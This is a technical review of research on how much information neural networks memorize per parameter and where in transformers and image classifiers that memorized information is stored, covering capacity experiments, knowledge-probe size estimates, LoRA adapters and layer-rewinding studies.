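Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, an open collection of web pages. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, so they couldn't calculate its information content in the same way and used other language models as the reference instead. One was the same size as the network under study but was trained on the entire dataset. The other, which they call the oracle, was whichever model compressed the evaluation text best, and it could be much larger.

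Total memorization, measured against the oracle, rose as the training set grew, then fell. Morris and colleagues attribute the fall to a full network replacing details of individual passages with patterns that help predict many. That is plausible, but the fall also includes information that the network still stores and the oracle's better predictions hide. Suppose the oracle encodes a passage in 200 bits, while the smaller network would need 240 if it had never been trained on the passage. Training on it leaves 30 bits of information specific to the passage in the network, which shortens the code to 210 bits. Because 210 is still more than 200, the formula gives a memorization of zero.

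Models also memorized text less evenly than random tokens. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more English text than it could hold and found that the passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized passages contained text in other languages, mainly Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one entire Japanese sequence from a single token. Repeated passages had been removed from the training text, so repetition can't explain these differences. The total number of bits a network stores therefore can't be used to infer how much it stores about any one passage.

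The capacity estimate predicted where loss on unseen text would stop rising and start falling. Performance on new passages got worse as the training set approached the network's capacity, then improved quickly once the set exceeded it. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the error falls, rises and then falls again. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network without room to store passages separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalization. The timing fits this explanation, but their experiment didn't test the mechanism directly.

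A network can generalize without first filling its capacity with memorized data. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Some models had estimated capacities well above the information needed to memorize the training answers, yet they learned the rule without memorizing the answers first. Only larger models showed grokking, in which a network fits its training data well before it succeeds on new examples. Song and Ye attribute the difference to whether a model is faster at learning the rule or at memorizing the answers. They measured how long each model took to learn division and how long it took to memorize the same number of random labels. Across ten versions of the task, the model size at which memorization became faster correlated strongly with the size at which grokking began, although grokking typically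 began at about 32% below the predicted size. Web text has no single rule like division, so this result doesn't refute the explanation Morris and colleagues give for text.

Morris and colleagues also compared ways of detecting memorization from a network's outputs. Extraction tests whether the network can correctly continue a training passage from its first 32 tokens. It succeeded on every passage when the training set was very small, but less often as the set grew. Membership inference, which uses a passage's loss to predict whether it was in the training set, was more sensitive. In some cases it scored 0.97 (random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1) while extraction found nothing.

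The success of membership inference depended on dataset size relative to capacity. Morris and colleagues fitted a curve to this relationship in small models, then tested it on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. If that model stores 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about 300 bits per passage when trained on 19 million passages and about 33 when trained on 171 million. They predicted membership inference scores of 0.95 and 0.55, and observed 0.96 and 0.55. The room available per passage thus helps predict whether an average passage leaves a detectable trace, but the unusual passages at the top of the memorization ranking can be far from average.

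### Synthetic biographies

Random tokens are convenient for measuring storage, but people want language models to store facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. A computer assigned each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. It then wrote each biography by choosing one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and putting the sentences in random order. The model could see the same facts hundreds of times, almost always in different words.

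A person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits of information. This is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible combinations, which is the product of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two choices of pronoun. The biographies also give the city where the person works, but the employer determines it, so it adds no information.

Names add a few more bits. There are 160 million possible names, and the model has to learn which $N$ of them belong to people in the population. This takes about $\log_2(160{,}000{,}000/N)$ bits per person. Even a perfect model can't predict which biography will come next, so the best it can do is give each of the $N$ names an equal probability.

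For an imperfect model, Allen-Zhu and Li use its loss on the names and attribute values. Let $\ell_{\text{name}}$ and $\ell_{\text{value}}$ be the average number of bits needed to encode a person's name and attributes with the model's help. The model then stores about

$$N\left(\log_2 160{,}000{,}000 - \ell_{\text{name}}\right) + N\left(47.6 - \ell_{\text{value}}\right)$$

bits. As in the experiment with random tokens, each term is a saving in code length, but here only the facts count. A model gets no credit for predicting "She spent her early years in."

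Allen-Zhu and Li prove a bit-complexity lower bound that connects this sum to the weights. They show, for a closely related kind of data, that a model can reach a given accuracy on average over random datasets only if its weights can take enough different settings to hold about that many bits. The datasets have to be random because a designer could build the answers to one fixed dataset into the architecture, with no trainable weights. The real model may store more than the bound, since it also has to store the sentence patterns.

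The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models whose data contained up to 1.8 bits per parameter learned it almost perfectly. Depth and width had little effect on the ratio, which was about the same in models without MLP layers and in models whose weights were rounded to 8 bits. It was modestly lower in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

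At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters holds 200 million bits. If the population has 3.8 million people, about one in 42 possible names is used, which adds 5.4 bits per person to the 47.6 for attributes. At 53 bits per person, 200 million bits is enough for about 3.8 million people, so the model can hold the facts in all their biographies without holding any particular sentence about them.

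With only 100 exposures per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that this also matters for rare facts in ordinary training data. A model may have room for a fact but fail to learn it because the fact seldom appears.

Adding other training data can greatly reduce how many bits a model stores about the facts being measured. In one experiment, biographies of the population under study made up one eighth of the training tokens, and the rest described 100 million other people. With 100 exposures to each fact about the studied population, the model stored about 20 times fewer bits of those facts than it did with 100 exposures and no other biographies. Compared with that same baseline, it stored 3 times fewer bits with 300 exposures and 1.3 times fewer with 1,000.

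The junk slowed the learning of the useful facts rather than simply using up the model's capacity. Each person in it appeared so rarely (0.05 to 0.2 times on average in the cases that Allen-Zhu and Li give) that the model learned almost nothing about them. When the researchers replaced the 100 million people with 1,000 who appeared repeatedly, the drop in stored useful knowledge disappeared. Adding a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the drop at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The architecture was the same throughout, so these totals are evidence about how much a model can learn from a mixture of data, not how much its weights can store.

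A bit count also doesn't show how a model can retrieve the information. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models further on questions and answers about one half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models answered most of these questions correctly, and their accuracy dropped noticeably only near full capacity. But in earlier work they had found that when each person has just one fixed biography, a model can learn to complete the text and still answer almost no questions about it. Models trained on such biographies still stored only slightly less than 2 bits per parameter. Two models can therefore store nearly the same number of bits about the same facts, even if one can answer most questions about them and the other almost none.

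### Why the estimates differ

In their study of grokking, Song and Ye adapted the method of Morris and colleagues and got a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained small transformers to predict a random label, one of 115, from four random tokens. The measurement counts only the information in the labels, about 6.8 bits each.

| Source | Data | What counts as stored | Training | Bits per parameter |
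|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token sequences | Every token | 1 million steps | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Names and attribute values | 1,000 or 100 exposures | About 2 or 1 |
| Song and Ye | Four random tokens and a label | The label | Up to 5,000 epochs | 0.785 |

These three experiments measure different quantities. A biography contains many words that carry no facts, and the model uses some of its weights to learn how such sentences work, which the measure doesn't count. In the label experiment, the network has to tell thousands of random inputs apart, but the measure doesn't count anything it retains about them. The experiment with random sequences counts every token, so less of what the network does goes unmeasured.

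Papers can also differ in how they count parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the embeddings of tokens that never occur in their data, so they count 88 million parameters in the standard small GPT-2 instead of the usual 124 million. If that model stored 2 bits per parameter by their count, it would store about 1.4 by the usual count.

Training length is another possible cause. Near saturation, Morris and colleagues' network had trained on each random sequence tens of thousands of times, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on each biographical fact 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li think further training would add little beyond 2 bits per parameter, because the loss had leveled off. Training on each random sequence only 1,000 times would make the comparison fairer. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter in models trained with 16-bit numbers, before any quantization (rounding the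 weights to fewer bits), although Morris and colleagues describe the figure as an estimate made through quantization.

Song and Ye recorded how many epochs a network took to fit 99% of its random labels, and found that the number depended mainly on how much of the network's estimated capacity the labels would fill. Their fitted curve gives about 37 epochs when the labels would fill a tenth of that capacity and about 3,100 when they would fill half. Stopping training after a fixed number of epochs can therefore make a network's capacity look smaller than it is. The epoch counts are high partly because Song and Ye tested accuracy while dropout was randomly switching off part of the network. Testing without dropout gave counts two to fourteen times lower.

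Dropout may also have lowered the capacity itself. At every training step it switched off a fifth of the signals inside the MLP layers, so the network couldn't rely on any one of them. Song and Ye also used strong weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. Both settings make it harder to adjust the weights precisely, which memorizing random labels requires. Their networks were also tiny, with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and training stopped after 100 epochs without progress. Any of these choices could explain part of the gap from 3.5 bits, and only experiments that change one at a time could show how much each contributes.

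Such a low figure is therefore weak evidence against the higher ones. Song and Ye use it to compare their own models and don't present it as a limit for transformers. The method carries over between the experiments, and so does the finding that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters when other conditions stay the same, but the constant of proportionality does not.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

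Companies often keep the number of parameters in their models secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tries to estimate this number by reversing the capacity argument: if a model can reproduce many facts that couldn't have been inferred, it must have enough weights to store them.

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Many ask when an obscure institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li assigned each question a level based on which of six models of increasing size could answer it. After removing ambiguous questions, Li scored 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Li then fitted a straight line to their accuracy against the logarithm of their size. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts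 models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active at once.

To estimate the size of a closed model, Li finds its score on the line and reads off the number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the model sizes on the line are a trillion parameters or more, so estimates in this range are more uncertain than the interval suggests.

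The capacity argument contributes little to the estimate of model size. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits. Even if every question took that many, all 1,400 answers would come to 12,600 bits, which would fit into 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The questions are meant as a sample of a vast number of similar facts, but nobody has counted those facts. An estimate in the trillions of parameters therefore comes from the line fitted to the open models. It depends on the assumption that closed models learned facts from similar data, with similar training, and answer questions in a similar way to the open ones.

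Li tested the method directly on open models, whose sizes are known, by leaving out one model at a time, refitting the line and estimating the missing model's size. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. Some errors were much larger. The method estimated about 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

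A harder test is whether the estimate stays the same when the number of parameters is fixed. Li scored 30 models with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Thinking raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which on Li's line corresponds to about twelve times as many parameters, although turning on the mode adds none. The average gain was only 2.3 points, or about 1.4 times as many parameters. Li's explanation is that reasoning helps models retrieve facts without adding to what they store, but a score based on answers can't distinguish better retrieval from more storage.

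Refusals, by contrast, make the estimates too low, because a model that declines to answer gets no points even if it knows the fact. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were about 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters, respectively. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats the estimates as lower bounds.

The scoring rule mattered even more. An earlier version of the test subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code replaced any negative score on a difficulty level with zero. Small models guess wrongly on many hard questions, so this raised their scores and flattened the line relating score to model size. As a result, a high score corresponded to a much larger model. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) pointed out this problem, along with ambiguous and incorrect questions. Its corrections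 cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro by a factor of about seven, from about 10.3 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li then dropped the penalty and removed 89 questions, and the revised estimate is about 5.3 trillion.

Li's comparison of models over time is better evidence that facts are hard to compress. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores for models of the same size rose by only about 0.13 points a month, and the confidence interval includes zero. The gain would have been about 1.3 points a month if models had improved at storing facts as quickly as some researchers say they have become more efficient at general tasks.

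Models of the same size can store different facts. For questions about places and institutions, Li found that the number of visits to the relevant Wikipedia page predicted well whether models answered correctly. Models were also more likely to give the name of a famous bridge correctly than the year it opened, probably because many texts that mention the bridge leave out the year. As in the biography experiments, what a model stores depends on how often a fact appears in training as well as on the model's capacity. A company could raise its model's estimated size by training it more heavily on reference works, without adding parameters.

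## What removing or adding components shows about location

Researchers can test which kinds of component contribute to a capacity such as 2 bits per parameter by leaving one kind out, training the smaller network from scratch and measuring how much it stores. Many researchers believe that transformers keep facts mainly in their MLP layers, so Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their biography experiments on networks with smaller MLP layers and on networks with none.

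### Training without MLP layers

In a GPT-2 model that uses $d$ numbers for each position, an attention layer has $4d^2$ weights. An MLP layer has $8d^2$, because it contains $4d$ neurons with $d$ incoming and $d$ outgoing weights each. The smaller MLP has only $d$ neurons, and so $2d^2$ weights. This is a quarter of the usual number, although Allen-Zhu and Li describe it in their main text as a reduction "by 1/4". They also trained mixture-of-experts models, in which 32 of these small MLPs, called experts, replace each MLP layer and every token goes to one of them.

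| Network | Weights per attention–MLP pair | Bits per parameter, 1,000 exposures | Bits per parameter, 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | $12d^2$ | About 2 | About 1 |
| Quarter-size MLPs | $6d^2$ | About 2 | About 1 |
| No MLPs | $4d^2$ | About 2 | More than 1.5 times lower than standard |
| 32 experts | $68d^2$ | 1.3 times lower than standard | 1.5 times lower than standard |

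These ratios count only the parameters that each network has. They show that training can store about 2 bits per weight in a network whose layers contain only attention. MLP layers still add capacity, because a network of the same width and depth without them has about a third as many weights and so stores about a third as many bits.

The drop at 100 exposures looks like an effect of learning speed, since it disappears with longer training. A badly chosen learning rate probably didn't cause it, because Allen-Zhu and Li tried three for the networks without MLPs and kept the best result. They found a similar effect with gated MLPs, a variant used in the LLaMA and Mistral models that multiplies the outputs of two sets of neurons. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 networks stored up to 1.3 times as many bits per parameter as LLaMA networks, and replacing LLaMA's gated MLPs with ordinary ones removed the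 gap in all but the smallest networks. At 1,000 exposures, there was little difference between the two architectures. So after short training, changing a component can alter how much a network stores simply because some components are harder to train.

A more basic limit is that retraining a network without one component doesn't show how much the other components store in the standard network. In the earlier example of two interchangeable matrices, training could put 90% of every fact in $A$ and 10% in $B$. If an experimenter removes $A$ before training, $B$ learns everything, and the new network performs as well as the old one. This shows that $B$ can hold all the facts, but not that it held more than 10% of each when $A$ was present. Similarly, the networks without MLPs support Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that attention layers can store knowledge, but they don't show how much those layers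 store in a network that also has MLPs.

Networks can also store about the same number of bits per parameter when their parameters are divided very differently among components. The embedding table has about 3% of the parameters in the small GPT-2 model, as Allen-Zhu and Li count them, but it had 99% in the largest experiment by Basareh and colleagues. Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter and found that their networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets.

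### Mixtures of experts

In the network with 32 experts, a token passes through the attention weights and one expert at each layer, so it uses $6d^2$ of every $68d^2$ weights, or 8.8%. If only one fixed set of experts stored anything, at the usual 2 bits per weight, the whole network would average about 11 times fewer bits per weight than a standard model. The measured average was only 1.3 times lower, so the experts together must hold a lot of different information.

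A theorem in *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) gives an idealized version of this result. Up to logarithmic factors, a network with $K$ experts can memorize $n$ items with about $n + K$ total parameters, using only about $n/K + K$ of them at a time. An ordinary transformer needs about $n$ parameters for the same task and uses them all. The proof divides the items among the experts, so each item is stored in one expert.

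Gradient descent doesn't necessarily store each fact in a single expert. A person's name and employer take up several tokens, and the network routes each token to an expert at every layer, so one fact could depend on many experts. Switching off the experts one at a time would test this.

### Swapping weights after training

A more direct test is to let a network learn its data with all its components present, and then change the network. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on random sequences of 100 bits. After 40,000 steps they replaced the whole dataset with new random sequences and trained for another 40,000 steps. By the end, the networks had learned the new sequences and forgotten the old ones.

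The researchers then restored the old MLP weights and kept the new attention weights. Without further training, these hybrid networks predicted the old sequences better than chance, so the old MLPs must have held information about those sequences that the new MLPs lacked. This is evidence about where an ordinarily trained network stores data, which retraining without MLPs can't provide.

This result doesn't show that the MLP held all the data. Recall was above chance, but some of the missing information may have been in the old attention weights. An old MLP may also work poorly with new attention weights even if it holds all the data. The new attention weights had themselves been trained on the old sequences for 40,000 steps and may have retained something about them. A cleaner test would pair the old MLP with attention weights from a network never trained on those sequences, if the two still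 worked together.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with attention set to zero, and these failed to learn the sequences. Without attention, the MLP never receives the earlier bits that identify the sequence, so the networks would fail wherever they stored the rest of it. Their failure therefore doesn't show that attention stores the sequences.

### How much of the network the total must fill

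Allen-Zhu and Li draw a stronger conclusion about location from quantization. After training networks with 16-bit numbers, they rounded each weight to 8 bits. Even networks storing the maximum of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter kept practically all of it. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the maximum to 0.7 bits per parameter. Since an 8-bit weight holds only 8 bits, Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the network must store knowledge very compactly "across all layers".

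The total itself implies something weaker. The following calculation is not in their paper, but it uses their figures. Suppose that a network has $P$ int8 weights and stores $2P$ bits, and that someone picks a fraction $f$ of the weights before seeing the data. If the other weights don't depend on the data, the chosen ones must hold everything. They have room for $8fP$ bits, so

$$8f \geq 2, \qquad f \geq 25\%.$$

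In a network of 100 million weights, at least 25 million must take part.

The minimum is lower if the choice of weights can depend on the data, because the choice itself carries information. Someone who puts a coin in one of four boxes can record 2 bits by the choice of box, whatever the coin is. There are about $2^{H(f)P}$ ways to choose $fP$ weights out of $P$, where

$$H(f) = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

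is the binary entropy. The choice can therefore carry up to $H(f)$ bits for every weight in the network. The smallest possible fraction satisfies

$$8f + H(f) = 2,$$

which gives $f \approx 0.17$. At that point the values of the chosen weights supply about 1.35 bits per parameter of the whole network, and their positions supply the other 0.65.

The choice of which whole layers store the data adds almost no information. There are only 220 ways to choose three layers out of 12, so the choice carries less than 8 bits, compared with hundreds of millions in the weights. If the 12 layers are equal in size and the embeddings are negligible, the minimum stays at 25%, or three layers. Saturation thus rules out storage in only one or two layers, but it would still allow nine of the 12 to hold nothing.

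A total of 2 bits per parameter also doesn't show how storage is divided between attention and MLPs. Attention has a third of the weights in a standard layer, so it would need to store 6 bits per weight to hold everything, which int8 allows. The networks without MLPs reached only about 2 bits per weight, so this is unlikely unless attention can store far more when MLPs are present. The MLPs have two thirds of the weights and would need to store 3 bits per weight. That may be possible, since the networks of Morris and colleagues averaged 3.5 bits per parameter on random tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li consider it unlikely that MLP layers alone store the knowledge, since attention can store it too. They may be right, but their totals don't rule out storage in the MLPs alone.

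If 4-bit weights had preserved 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, they would have raised the minimum share of weights involved in storage to one half. They didn't preserve that much, but Allen-Zhu and Li used only one existing method to round the weights after training, and they suggest that training with rounding in mind may work better. The failure at 4 bits therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge needs more than 4 bits per weight.

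Allen-Zhu and Li also describe a more direct experiment, which they left out of the paper because they didn't find it particularly interesting. They give no figures for it. They removed the last layer of a trained network and probed for the remaining knowledge. If each of 12 layers held a separate twelfth of the facts, about 92% would remain. In networks near capacity, much less could be left. They compare the network to a safe with combination locks, where each layer is needed to open it.

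This supports the idea that recall depends on several layers working together. However, the last layer may also convert what earlier layers retrieved into a form the probe can read. Removing that layer would then hide facts stored elsewhere, a usual problem with ablation.

### A single item, and networks with room to spare

Even at saturation, these minimums don't apply to individual items. A network could store each item in its own few weights or spread every item across all of its weights, as in the earlier example of two networks that each store a hundred strings. Both arrangements would satisfy the 25% minimum.

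A random sequence from Morris and colleagues' experiments carries 704 bits, which would fit in 88 int8 weights. Those weights could all belong to one MLP neuron, which has 512 weights in a network of width 256, or they could be scattered across every layer.

When a network is below saturation, the total amount it stores puts a weaker limit on how few weights could hold even the whole dataset. If an int8 network stores 1 bit per parameter, as after 100 exposures, the minimum is 12.5% of the weights for a set fixed in advance and about 7.6% for one chosen afterwards. At 0.1 bits per parameter, the minimums are 1.25% and about 0.6%. A single layer of a 12-layer network would then have more than enough capacity for all the stored data, though training might still use all 12 layers.

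### Adding weights in a known place

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by freezing a trained network and giving it a small set of new weights to learn with. Anything the network then learns must be in the new weights, because nothing else changes. LoRA, a common method for adapting language models cheaply, does this by adding a product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix $W$:

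$$W_{\text{new}} = W + c\,BA.$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, while $c$ is a fixed number. If $W$ has 192 rows and 768 columns, it contains 147,456 weights. With rank 1, $B$ is one column of 192 numbers and $A$ is one row of 768, so together they have 960. A higher rank adds columns to $B$ and rows to $A$. Together, $A$ and $B$ are called an adapter.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity with the same kind of 704-bit random sequences that Morris and colleagues used. Their smallest frozen network had four layers and 2.2 million weights, and had been pretrained on English Wikipedia articles. They added different adapters to it and trained them for up to 256,000 steps. For comparison, they also trained all the network's weights (full fine-tuning).

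| What training could change | Trainable weights | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Adapter on attention and MLP, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on MLP only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on attention and MLP, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Adapter on attention only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Adapter on attention and MLP, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

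The MLP adapter stored about 1.5 times as much per weight as the attention adapter, with nearly the same number of weights, so the location of the new weights affected how much they could store. Prompt tuning was a more extreme case. It leaves every layer unchanged and trains 190 lists of numbers placed before the input. These lists contained 36,000 trainable numbers but stored only 0.19 bits per number.

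The gap between MLP and attention adapters was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. After 16,000 steps, an MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per weight and an attention adapter of similar size stored 0.53. When the researchers tripled the learning rate, the MLP adapter stored about as much as before, but the attention adapter stored nothing. On the small network, where they could train for longer, the MLP adapter's advantage shrank from 1.9 times at 16,000 steps to 1.5 times at 256,000. As in the biography experiments, attention's disadvantage seems to be partly that it learns more slowly.

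Tan and colleagues describe the capacities they measured as lower bounds. As in the earlier capacity experiments, gradient descent may have missed better weights, and the measured capacities were still rising when training stopped. On the small network, they grew by 2 to 7% in the last doubling of training time. Most of the runs on larger language models ended after 16,000 steps, when growth was faster. For example, the capacity of a rank-1 adapter on all the layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 2.22 bits per weight at 16,000 steps to 2.53 at 64,000.

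This way of counting bits also leaves out some learning. A network trained on real text gives random tokens low probability, so it predicts them worse than a uniform guess would. The small frozen network needed 1,165 bits on average to encode a 704-bit sequence. An adapter's learning counts as storage only after it brings a sequence's code below 704 bits. In one run on Qwen2.5-0.5B with 6,400 sequences, training shortened the code for unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, but the run counted as storing nothing because no training sequence fell below 704.

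The frozen weights also affect how much an adapter can store, even though they hold no information about the random sequences. Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to an untrained network with random weights, and it stored only 0.71 bits per weight. This network's output scores were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. When the researchers added one trainable number to multiply those scores, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight. With the same multiplier, the adapter stored 2.96 bits per weight on the network trained on Wikipedia.

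Weights can be necessary for retrieving training data without storing it. Replacing the frozen random weights with different random ones would probably stop the network from recalling the sequences, because the adapter learned to work with the originals. A researcher who ran this ablation without knowing how the network was trained might conclude that the frozen weights stored the sequences, even though everything learned about them is still in the adapter.

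Like the networks without MLPs, the adapters on one kind of layer show only where information can be stored when it can't be stored anywhere else. With the rank-3 adapter on all layers, information could be stored in any kind of layer, but the total amount stored doesn't show how much went into each kind.

A component can also have room for an item without storing it. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct an adapter with 2.2 million weights, enough for about 4 million bits at 2 bits per weight. They planted random two-digit codes in the training data and compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the correct answers, stored 92% of the information in the codes. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model when its own sampled answers are correct, stored none. Even for codes that appeared 64 times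 in the data, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 sampled answers were right, so it rarely received a reward for giving the correct code.

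## Finding memorized labels in image and text classifiers

To find where an ordinarily trained network stores something it has memorized, researchers can assign random labels to some of the training pictures. The network can learn these labels only by memorizing them, because no general pattern predicts them. The other pictures keep their correct labels, so the network also learns to recognize cats and trucks. Researchers can then check whether an intervention removes the memorized labels, the general ability or both.

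Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* that randomly drawn labels should sometimes be correct. Otherwise a picture randomly labeled "cat" is never a cat, so features of dogs and trucks help to predict "cat". With ten classes, this helps only slightly, because a network that recognizes the true class can rule it out and guess the label correctly one time in nine instead of one in ten. With two classes, the wrong label is always the other one, so the network only has to memorize that the example is an exception.

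*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) also uses wrong labels, but to measure how much a network memorizes. It measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on the labels it was given, once the true class is known. Like a capacity figure, this measure uses only the network's outputs and doesn't show where the memorized labels are stored.

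### The case for the later layers

Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16 and other convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter's output is called a channel. The pictures came mainly from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and in one set of runs half the labels were random.

At each layer, the researchers collected the neurons' outputs for 50 pictures per class, so each class formed a cloud of points. They then estimated how many clouds per dimension a flat boundary could separate if all the points in a cloud shared one random yes-or-no label. This measure extends Cover's count for the perceptron from points to clouds, and it is higher when the clouds are compact and well separated. The mislabeled pictures can be grouped into clouds by either their random labels or their true classes.

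When accuracy on new pictures peaked, the clouds based on random labels scored near the theoretical minimum in every layer. By the end of training, their score had risen sharply, but only in the later layers. The early layers still grouped the same pictures by true class.

Stephenson and colleagues then rewound one layer of the finished network, resetting it to its weights from an earlier checkpoint. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer restored accuracy on new pictures to more than 90% of its peak, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights. Rewinding an early layer did not produce a similar recovery.

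Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how early in its layers a network reaches its final answer. At each layer, they found the 30 training pictures whose neuron outputs were most similar to those for a given picture, and took a majority vote of their labels. A picture's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this vote matches the network's final answer onward. They trained VGG-16 on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset with 40% of the labels randomized. The vote tended to put mislabeled pictures in their original class in the early layers, then switched to the randomly assigned class in the later ones.

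However, the nearest-neighbor vote is likely to detect a memorized label only in later layers, even if the network stores it in an early one. Suppose an early layer gives a cat picture mislabeled "truck" a distinctive feature, which later layers use to output "truck". The picture's neighbors in the early layer are still mostly cats, so the vote there is "cat".

### Changing one layer at a time

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the view that networks memorize in their later layers. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-9 and ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer (ViT), which treats patches of a picture as tokens. They changed 10% of the training labels to a wrong class, then trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 or on one of two digit-image datasets, MNIST and SVHN.

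"Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?" first uses a method called gradient accounting, which compares the gradient from the mislabeled pictures with the gradient from the correctly labeled ones in each layer. The mislabeled pictures were a tenth of the data but contributed about as much to the gradient as the other nine tenths, and no layer stood out. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites, stayed below −0.75 for most of the period in which ResNet-9 learned the wrong labels.

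This is weaker evidence about location than it seems, because the two parts add up to the gradient that training follows:

$$g_{\text{correct}} + g_{\text{wrong}} = g_{\text{total}}.$$

Maini and colleagues report that the total was much smaller than either part. In any layer where this is true, the two parts must be nearly equal in size and nearly opposite in direction, regardless of where the network ends up storing the labels.

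Rewinding is more informative. Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier checkpoint and counted how many of the wrong labels the network still gave. Rewinding the final layers made little difference, even with weights from before epoch 30, when the whole network gave fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. Some other layers mattered, but which ones depended on the network and the data. In ResNet-50, for example, the most important group of layers was the third on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The layers that mattered for wrong labels also tended to matter for correct ones, so rewinding couldn't show whether a layer stored wrong labels or was needed for all predictions.

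To separate these, the researchers reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labeled pictures only. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, the network again produced nearly 100% of the wrong labels. The retraining data didn't include those labels, so the information must have come from the frozen layers, which means the reset layer was redundant for memorization.

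A failure to recover the wrong labels is ambiguous. The reset layer may have stored them, or retraining may have found different weights that work equally well for the correctly labeled pictures but no longer fit how the frozen layers process the mislabeled ones. On MNIST, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% partway through retraining the fifth layer, then fell below 10%. The frozen layers never changed, so they still held enough information to recover most of those labels. The test can therefore show that a layer is redundant but not that it is necessary. Maini and colleagues state this rule, although their appendix calls the fourth and fifth layers important for memorizing mislabeled examples.

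A redundant layer can still store labels. If two layers each hold a copy of the same labels, either one can be retrained without the network losing them. The test rules out the last layer as the only place where the labels are stored, but that layer may still hold some of them.

Maini and colleagues repeated the tests on correctly labeled but unusual pictures, which networks mostly misclassify unless they have trained on them. Any single layer could be retrained on typical pictures alone, and the network still classified the unusual ones correctly. They conclude that memorization of unusual pictures is even more dispersed. By their own rule, however, the tests firmly show only that no single layer was necessary.

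### Critical neurons and storing neurons

Maini and colleagues then searched for individual neurons, counting each channel in a convolutional layer as one neuron. For each of 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled pictures, they used gradients to find the neuron whose removal would most hurt the prediction for that picture with little effect on other training pictures. They switched it off and repeated this until the prediction changed. They also added random noise to the input and averaged the predictions, so that the results wouldn't depend on tiny quirks of a single input.

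Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabeled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. Fewer than ten were enough for over 90% of the mislabeled pictures. The neurons were scattered over many layers, in a similar pattern for both kinds of picture. Maini and colleagues conclude that a small set of neurons, dispersed across the network, is responsible for memorizing each example.

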